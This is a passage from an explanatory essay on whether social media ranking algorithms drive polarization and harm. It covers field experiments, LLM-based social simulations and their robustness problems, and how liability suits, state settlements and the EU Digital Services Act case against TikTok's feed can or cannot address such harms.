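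The effects on use were small. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. Its usual ranking may not be the best way to hold people's attention, in which case X could adopt some improvements without reducing the time people spend there. But the researchers measured active time on computers, not revenue, so the results don't show what a company would earn or lose.

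The rankers had no detectable effect on wellbeing, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't improve people's scores on a test of recent headlines. Participants reported slightly more trust in other people, a difference of 1.7 points out of 100.

They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, a decline of 0.038 SD on an index covering meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting events and content they considered bad for the world. The decline was largest for Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, at 0.068 and 0.064 SD. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the rankers needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is depressing even when it reduces hostility. The added posts may also have displaced ones that people valued.

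Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the comparison is probably fair. But the people who stayed may be unusually patient. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the software behind the first two rankers in the table, helped fund the experiment.

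William Brady and colleagues tested whether Bluesky users would enjoy a feed that limited the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 US election and randomly assigned them to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The third feed moved down posts from people who post unusually often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

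The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other side. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one, and its users judged more accurately how inappropriate others found toxic posts. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

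This is encouraging for companies that worry about driving people away, but enjoyment is not the same as viewing time or advertising revenue. Bluesky's users lean left. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how participants posted, liked or shared. Brady, quoted by Northwestern University, concludes that engagement-based ranking shapes what people see more reliably than what they do, at least over two months.

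The two experiments weaken the claim that every improvement seriously hurts a company's business. More ambitious changes still might, because the changes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that only slightly reduced the time people spent on the platforms also did little to reduce polarization. Making the changes twice as strong might double the benefit and still lose few users, or it might drive many of them away.

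### Networks and human choice

Earlier evidence suggests that ranking causes only part of the harm. Facebook's arrival at American colleges appears to have worsened students' mental health before the site had a ranked feed, and users can be stuck on a platform simply because their friends are there. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried to isolate the network's role by building a simple platform with simulated users.

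They created 500 users, each based on a respondent to an American election survey, and had a language model decide what each one would do. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated users wrote posts about news stories, reposted other people's posts and chose whom to follow. Three familiar problems appeared:

- Users mostly followed people from their own party. On an index where −1 means that all ties stay within a group and 1 means that all ties cross between groups, the average was −0.84, equivalent to about 92% of ties staying within the group.
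- A tenth of the users had 75–80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, most of them in a stronger form than a real company would accept.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Show recommended posts in chronological order | Attention much less concentrated, but partisan users gained influence |
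| Favour posts with fewer reposts | Attention somewhat less concentrated |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour posts with signs of empathy and reasoning | More ties between parties and less advantage for partisans, but attention slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change to the network, but more following and reposting |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change |

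The problems may come from the structure of social media itself, in which people repost what provokes them, reposts introduce new accounts to follow, and those accounts determine what people see next. If so, adjusting the ranking won't break the cycle.

However, the original version of Larooij and Törnberg's platform included a simple engagement-based recommender. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from strangers. Larooij and Törnberg describe the problems as arising without recommendation algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with this design. Their results also suggest that ranking mattered. When they stopped choosing the strangers' posts by popularity, the most-followed user's follower count fell from about 203 to 56.

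The evidence on political separation supports the paper's argument better, since users kept following their own side under every ranking tested. But none of the six changes affected the five posts from followed accounts, so they tested only a partial redesign. Favouring empathy and reasoning improved the average index from −0.84 to −0.74, which is small compared with chance variation, since one of the five runs of the original platform also reached −0.74.

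A deeper problem is that simulated users may not behave like people. A language model told to act as a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would, because it has learned a stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns when they ran the original platform with two other language models, but those models could share the stereotype. They warn that language models carry social biases and call their findings a starting point.

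Small details of a simulation can also change its results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 100 users and described the users to the language model in either bullet points or prose. With GPT-5.2, this choice changed a measure of how much users interacted with like-minded people by 0.194, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the size of the recommendation feed changed it by only 0.001. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the style of description made almost no difference. Their companion paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), argues that claims about the effects of platform changes need the strictest robustness checks, because people may mistake such claims for predictions.

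Simulations can still help researchers choose what to test. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, inserted news posts into the feeds of thousands of simulated users and found that engagement with news rose, as it had in a comparable study of real people. In the control group, news received 1.1% of the simulated users' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Inserting two news posts at random places in a feed of forty raised this to 7.6%, and putting them near the top raised it to 40.8%. Real people seem unlikely to respond so strongly, and Li and colleagues compared only the results for inserted news with human data. They measured engagement with news rather than any harm.

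The effects of ranking are hard to separate from those of the network, since X's algorithm changed whom people followed. A different formula might lead to a different network over several years, but a test that starts with today's network and lasts a few weeks would not detect that change.

People prefer their own side, compare themselves with others and pass on what provokes them. A ranking formula can make these habits more or less damaging, but it doesn't eliminate them. No one knows how much of the harm would remain under the best possible ranking.

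### What a platform-wide change might do

Stray and colleagues expect better rankings to achieve more if a platform adopts them for everyone. They give three reasons.

First, the extension worked only on computers, whereas most social media use happens on phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but they could still see the usual feed on their phones. If 40% of their use went through the altered feeds and the effect is proportional to exposure, altering the feeds on every device would narrow the gap between the parties by 3.75 degrees instead of 1.5.

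People also influence one another. Someone who becomes less hostile may post fewer attacks, which makes other people's feeds less hostile. Most of this benefit is lost in an experiment that changes participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds.

A platform-wide change to the ranking formula would give journalists, politicians and other content makers a reason to write differently, which a small trial does not. If small trials understate the harm of engagement-based ranking for this reason, they may also understate the benefits of a better formula.

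But nobody has measured how much larger the effect would be. A platform-wide change would need about seventeen times the effect measured in the experiment to reverse the whole long-term rise in American affective polarization, which is about 25 degrees. That multiple is within the range of Cunningham's rough guess about the total effect of existing social media platforms, but the guess doesn't cover the benefits of a new ranking.

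A wider launch could also have unwelcome effects. Content makers might learn to imitate the signs of compassion that the software detects. Users who found the new feed slightly worse might move to a competitor, and those who left might be the most hostile users, whom the ranking was meant to influence. The small decline in reported experiences might grow or disappear once the designers improved the rankers. Six months is long enough for the novelty of a new feed to wear off, but the experiment could not show how a whole platform would eventually adjust.

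Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use or create feeds designed to reduce hostility. The project should show whether people keep using such a feed when they are free to leave. It will show less about how these feeds would affect everyone else, because the people who choose them may be less hostile to begin with. A better test of those effects would make such a feed the default for a whole country, on phones as well as computers, and compare that country with similar ones over a year or more.

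## What product rules, liability and systemic-risk law can reach

Companies are unlikely to give a whole country a less profitable feed as an experiment, but a law or a series of lawsuits might force them to change their feeds. Three kinds of law apply to recommender systems, and they differ in what someone has to prove.

| | Content rules | Liability | Systemic-risk law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must prove | An item breaks the law or the platform's rules | A fault in the product or the company's conduct harmed a particular person | The company assessed a risk poorly or did too little to reduce it |
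| Needs an identified victim? | No | Yes | No |
| Usual result | The platform removes the item | The company pays damages | The company pays a fine or changes its service |

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old girl watches a few lawful videos about dieting and body shape. The feed responds to how long she watches by showing her 1,500 more over the next six months, and she develops an eating disorder during that time.

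### Content rules

A reviewer who checked the 1,500 videos one at a time could correctly approve them all. European officials investigating TikTok deliberately chose videos of this kind. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the videos broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, and that one official called them the "least harmful" category of content. The officials, who mentioned trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", objected to the repetition.

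Stricter rules would catch some harmful videos but also some useful ones. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, describes platforms showing videos of people relapsing to users who had been watching videos about recovery from eating disorders. Some people with an eating disorder find that relapse videos help them recover, while others may find them harmful.

Platforms can also demote "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a rule. According to the eSafety Commissioner, they do this routinely, often without explaining it to users. Demotion might spare the girl some extreme dieting videos, but it wouldn't affect a video of someone eating a salad, which isn't borderline. A platform could instead cap the number of dieting videos it shows any one person. That rule would apply to the feed as a whole, since the thousandth video may be no worse than the first.

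### The Los Angeles verdict

The girl could sue the company for negligence in an American court. She would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. Against her simplest argument, that the videos made her ill, the company could invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

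Lawyers for K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, got around this by concentrating on features that social media companies had designed themselves, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

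On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million. According to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), half was compensation and half was punitive damages, with $2.1 million of the punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks.

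The companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. Kuhl found substantial evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what she watched (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Kuhl held that Section 230 does not cover a company's own design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026). She also rejected the companies' First Amendment defense.

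Meta appealed the verdict on 7 July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed on 13 July. YouTube had argued at the trial that it is not a social media platform. A higher court could still overturn the verdict.

Design is hard to separate from content, since nobody would scroll for hours through a feed with no content. But a product can be at fault even if it needs something harmless to work. If a bookshop's shelves collapse on a customer, the shop may be liable whatever the books are about. The comparison fits a notification sent at two in the morning, and it fits autoplay fairly well. It fits ranking much less well, because the purpose of ranking is to choose content.

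K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that the design harmed her regardless of content. The girl in the invented case could sue on the same basis over lost sleep or compulsive use, but she would have more trouble suing over her eating disorder, because 1,500 baking videos would probably not have caused it.

The second plaintiff due for trial in Los Angeles, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., might have tested this. He claimed he developed anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) after becoming addicted to the platforms (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Social Media’s Addictive Features on Trial*). He settled confidentially with Google, TikTok and Snap. In July, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta without payment, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*.

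### Proving the cause of one person's illness

Even without Section 230, the girl would have to show that the feed made her ill. Suppose that 4% of girls her age develop an eating disorder without heavy exposure to dieting videos, and 6% do with it. If exposure explains the whole difference, it accounts for two of every six cases among the exposed girls. In general, with $R$ as the ratio of the two risks, the share of exposed cases that exposure caused is

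$$\frac{R-1}{R}=\frac{1.5-1}{1.5}=\frac{1}{3}$$

This assumes that exposure adds new cases and does not merely worsen or hasten existing ones. Each exposed girl with the illness then has a one-in-three chance of being among those the feed harmed. A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not, so none of the six girls could win on these statistics alone, although the feed caused two of their illnesses. The illness would have to be more than twice as common among exposed girls as among unexposed girls. In the British survey of 14-year-olds that Haidt and Rausch cite, the heaviest users of social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as the lightest. Even if social media caused the entire difference, which a survey cannot establish, the chance would be only about one half.

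A plaintiff can strengthen the statistical case with evidence about her own life, such as viewing records, medical notes and the order of events. The Los Angeles jurors also didn't have to find that the platforms were the only cause. According to ABC News, Meta responded to the verdict by calling teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and denying that any one app could be blamed for it. That point is reasonable for populations but weaker for a person whose records are before the court. Liability therefore works best for people with heavy, well-documented exposure, and badly for a shift of 0.03 SD across 100 million people, because none of them could show that they were harmed.

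### Suits by schools and states

Meta's share of the $6 million is $4.2 million. At its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, the company takes in that much about every eleven minutes. The verdict matters to Meta mainly because thousands of people have brought similar claims. Belcher reports in *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* that more test trials in Los Angeles are due later in 2026 and in 2027.

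Some of the other plaintiffs are public bodies, including about 1,200 school districts that want platforms to pay what the districts say they have spent on a mental health crisis among pupils. Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026) describes the first of these cases, which Breathitt County in Kentucky settled with all four companies before its June trial. The settlements totaled $27 million, according to Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026), and the next case is from a district in Tucson, Arizona. Because school districts are not users, these suits could extend liability to harm to third parties, but no jury has yet decided whether a platform owes a school district anything.

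States can also sue under consumer protection law over what a company told the public. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). Meta has said it will appeal.

The largest case ended in August. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month's revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. The states had accused it of designing features to addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Under the proposed settlement, Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily use of Instagram and Facebook, stop push notifications during weekday school hours, check ages more strictly, and limit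 features that encourage social comparison, such as counts of likes. It also promised controls on harmful material about eating disorders. The daily cap would reduce the number of dieting videos the girl could see, however they were ranked, but none of the terms Ortutay lists would change what the ranking maximises while she is using the apps.

### Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has about 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design and use. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and civic debate, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.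 Platforms must consider how their recommender systems affect each risk. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

Under this law, the European Commission could act against the platform without knowing about the girl's case. It would have to show that the platform had not properly examined how its feed produces long runs of dieting videos, or that its safeguards did not work, but it would not need to prove that the feed caused any particular illness. A fine would not pay for the girl's treatment.

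The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and has issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026.

| Date | Subject | What the Commission found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Addictive design | TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night, and its time-management tools are easy to dismiss |
| 24 July | Minors' accounts | Minors can make their accounts public, and TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user |
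| 6 November | Rabbit holes | TikTok did not properly assess or reduce the risk from repeated videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image |

None of these is a final decision. TikTok strongly rejected the February findings (Tamsut, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*, 2026) and called the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026). The company may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing (IT-Online). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious, repeated and long-lasting the breach was. A case can also end without a fine, as another part of the investigation, on advertising transparency, did when it was settled through binding commitments in December 2025 (Eunews, 2026).

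In February the Commission said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) suggests switching off infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. The July findings concern minors who post videos. The IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that even people without a TikTok account may be able to watch what a minor posts publicly.

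The November findings deal most directly with ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is body image. Martin reports that officials want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than implicit signals such as viewing time. They believe this is the first time any regulator has acted against engagement-based recommendation itself.

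TikTok would have to change its scoring formula to put less weight on predicted viewing time and more on choices such as following a topic or pressing "Not interested". This would help the girl if she lingers on dieting videos she never asked for, but much less if she follows twenty dieting accounts, as someone with an eating disorder well might.

The Commission also judged TikTok's existing tools ineffective. One of them, "dispersion", spaces out similar videos, which can break up a run of them without reducing the total very much. If only one video in ten is about body image, a user who watches 300 videos a day still sees thirty, more than twice the daily number of depression and self-harm items that Molly Russell received. The Commission found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not interested" button stops working after a while. The earlier audit with automated accounts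 found that the button worked, but both results could be right if the effect wears off after a longer time than the audit covered.

Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence about TikTok. Officials told reporters that they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and had obtained internal documents and data. They kept their specific testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. The secrecy is sensible, but it leaves TikTok as the main party able to find mistakes in the evidence.

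### Restrictions on children's feeds and accounts

A legislature can avoid most of these arguments by banning a feature outright, because an inspector can see whether autoplay is on without assessing any risk. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. X's formula already subtracts points for "not interested", so a company might argue that a similar feed complied because it didn't rely "solely" on engagement. Isola (2026) writes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the EU's forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to let people switch off autoplay and infinite scroll.

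Australia instead requires platforms covered by its law to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. In March 2026 the government tied the definition of those platforms more closely to their design, including recommender features and endless feeds. It has also promised a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In its May 2026 paper, the eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the age rule, gives no estimate of the rule's effect on wellbeing.

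The Australian rule applies to whole groups of friends at once, so it could free teenagers who feel they have to be on social media because their friends are, but it could also take away contact that some of them depend on. Some under-16s might keep watching without an account and lose any safety settings it would have had.

Optional feeds and controls have a weaker record. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling, often a chronological one. The eSafety Commissioner notes that people find chronological feeds less engaging and often switch back. It adds that platforms often do not publish how many users choose them, and cites a British survey in which only 26% of users had ever used content controls. In another British study, explaining what the controls restricted made young people less likely to use them, perhaps because it made them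 curious.

### Free expression and the choice of topics

Any limit on what a feed recommends affects lawful speech. A singer who writes about grief could lose listeners under a rule against repeatedly recommending sad content, and someone recently bereaved might want those songs. People who post about recovering from an eating disorder could lose their audience along with people who promote eating disorders.

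European officials reply that their case is not about removing content. A video that the feed shows less often stays on the platform, where people can search for it, and no one has a right to a particular place in a stranger's feed. Article 34 also lists harm to fundamental rights, including free expression, among the systemic risks, so a platform that suppressed lawful posts too readily would itself be creating a systemic risk. These are good answers to the charge of censorship, but they are less reassuring to creators whose audience comes almost entirely from recommendations.

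A related objection, that regulators would be choosing what people see, is weak against a rule about signals. If a feed gives less weight to viewing time and more to what users ask for, users choose the topics, and neither the company nor the Commission has to decide whether sadness is bad for them. The objection is much stronger against dispersion, because someone has to list the subjects that become harmful when repeated.

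A rule about signals may not be enough to protect the girl who follows twenty dieting accounts. To protect her, the platform must override her stated wishes on a subject that somebody else has judged dangerous. Most people would accept this for a 15-year-old with an eating disorder, but far fewer would accept it for an adult training for a marathon, whose viewing history might look much the same.

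### Risk assessments as paperwork

Companies write their own risk assessments, and a company can write a careful one without changing its feed. TikTok's 2025 assessment partly supports this concern. In it, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules. But Isola points out that TikTok gives a single rating to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison. TikTok rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

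Part of the evidence for the lower rating is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that break no rule. The assessment also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measures user tools by how many people adopt them. If a million people refresh their feeds and the dieting videos return within an hour, the tool has a million users but almost no benefit. Companies are hard to compare too. According to the eSafety Commissioner, platforms use different definitions and data collection methods, which makes assessments and audits under the Act inconsistent.

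Even a weak assessment helps a regulator. TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, so the regulator could move on to what the company had done about them. But the process is slow. The Commission took two years and nine months to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes, while X changed the weight it gives to "not interested" four times in about four months.

Regulators could ask for better numbers, such as the share of minors who see more than twenty videos a day on a listed subject, with and without the safeguard. TikTok appears to have been able to make this comparison. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos related to sadness and suicide. The review found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant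 to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

Nasca's case shows the harm of withholding a safeguard from a control group when the company has good reason to think it protects people. A platform could reduce that harm by leaving minors out of control groups, keeping the tests short, or testing two safeguards against each other.

### Non-users and publishers

The person who caught a disease from a neighbour who had been persuaded not to vaccinate would get little help from any of these laws. Content rules would not cover a true story about a rare side effect. A lawsuit would have to trace the infection to the neighbour, the neighbour's decision to the story, and the story's reach to the ranking. In the United States it would also face Section 230, because the complaint would be about content. The school districts are in a stronger position because they can at least show what the harm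 cost them.

Systemic-risk law formally covers this harm because Article 34 includes public health, but the Commission's three findings against TikTok this year all concern the platform's users. Article 34 also does not explicitly require platforms to run the regional comparisons that could show whether a safeguard had reduced illness among non-users.

The law has even more difficulty reaching a newspaper that writes angrier headlines because they rank better. The headlines are accurate, readers have no injury to sue over, and people who would have preferred a calmer paper don't know what they missed. Article 34 covers harm to civic debate, so the Commission could in principle ask a platform how its ranking weights affect what publishers write. The platform could truthfully answer that its A/B tests show no change, but those tests miss this kind of adaptation. If the Commission forced the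 platform to change the weights, editors might return to calmer headlines or find something else that ranked well. The Commission could not order editors to write calmer headlines without controlling the press.
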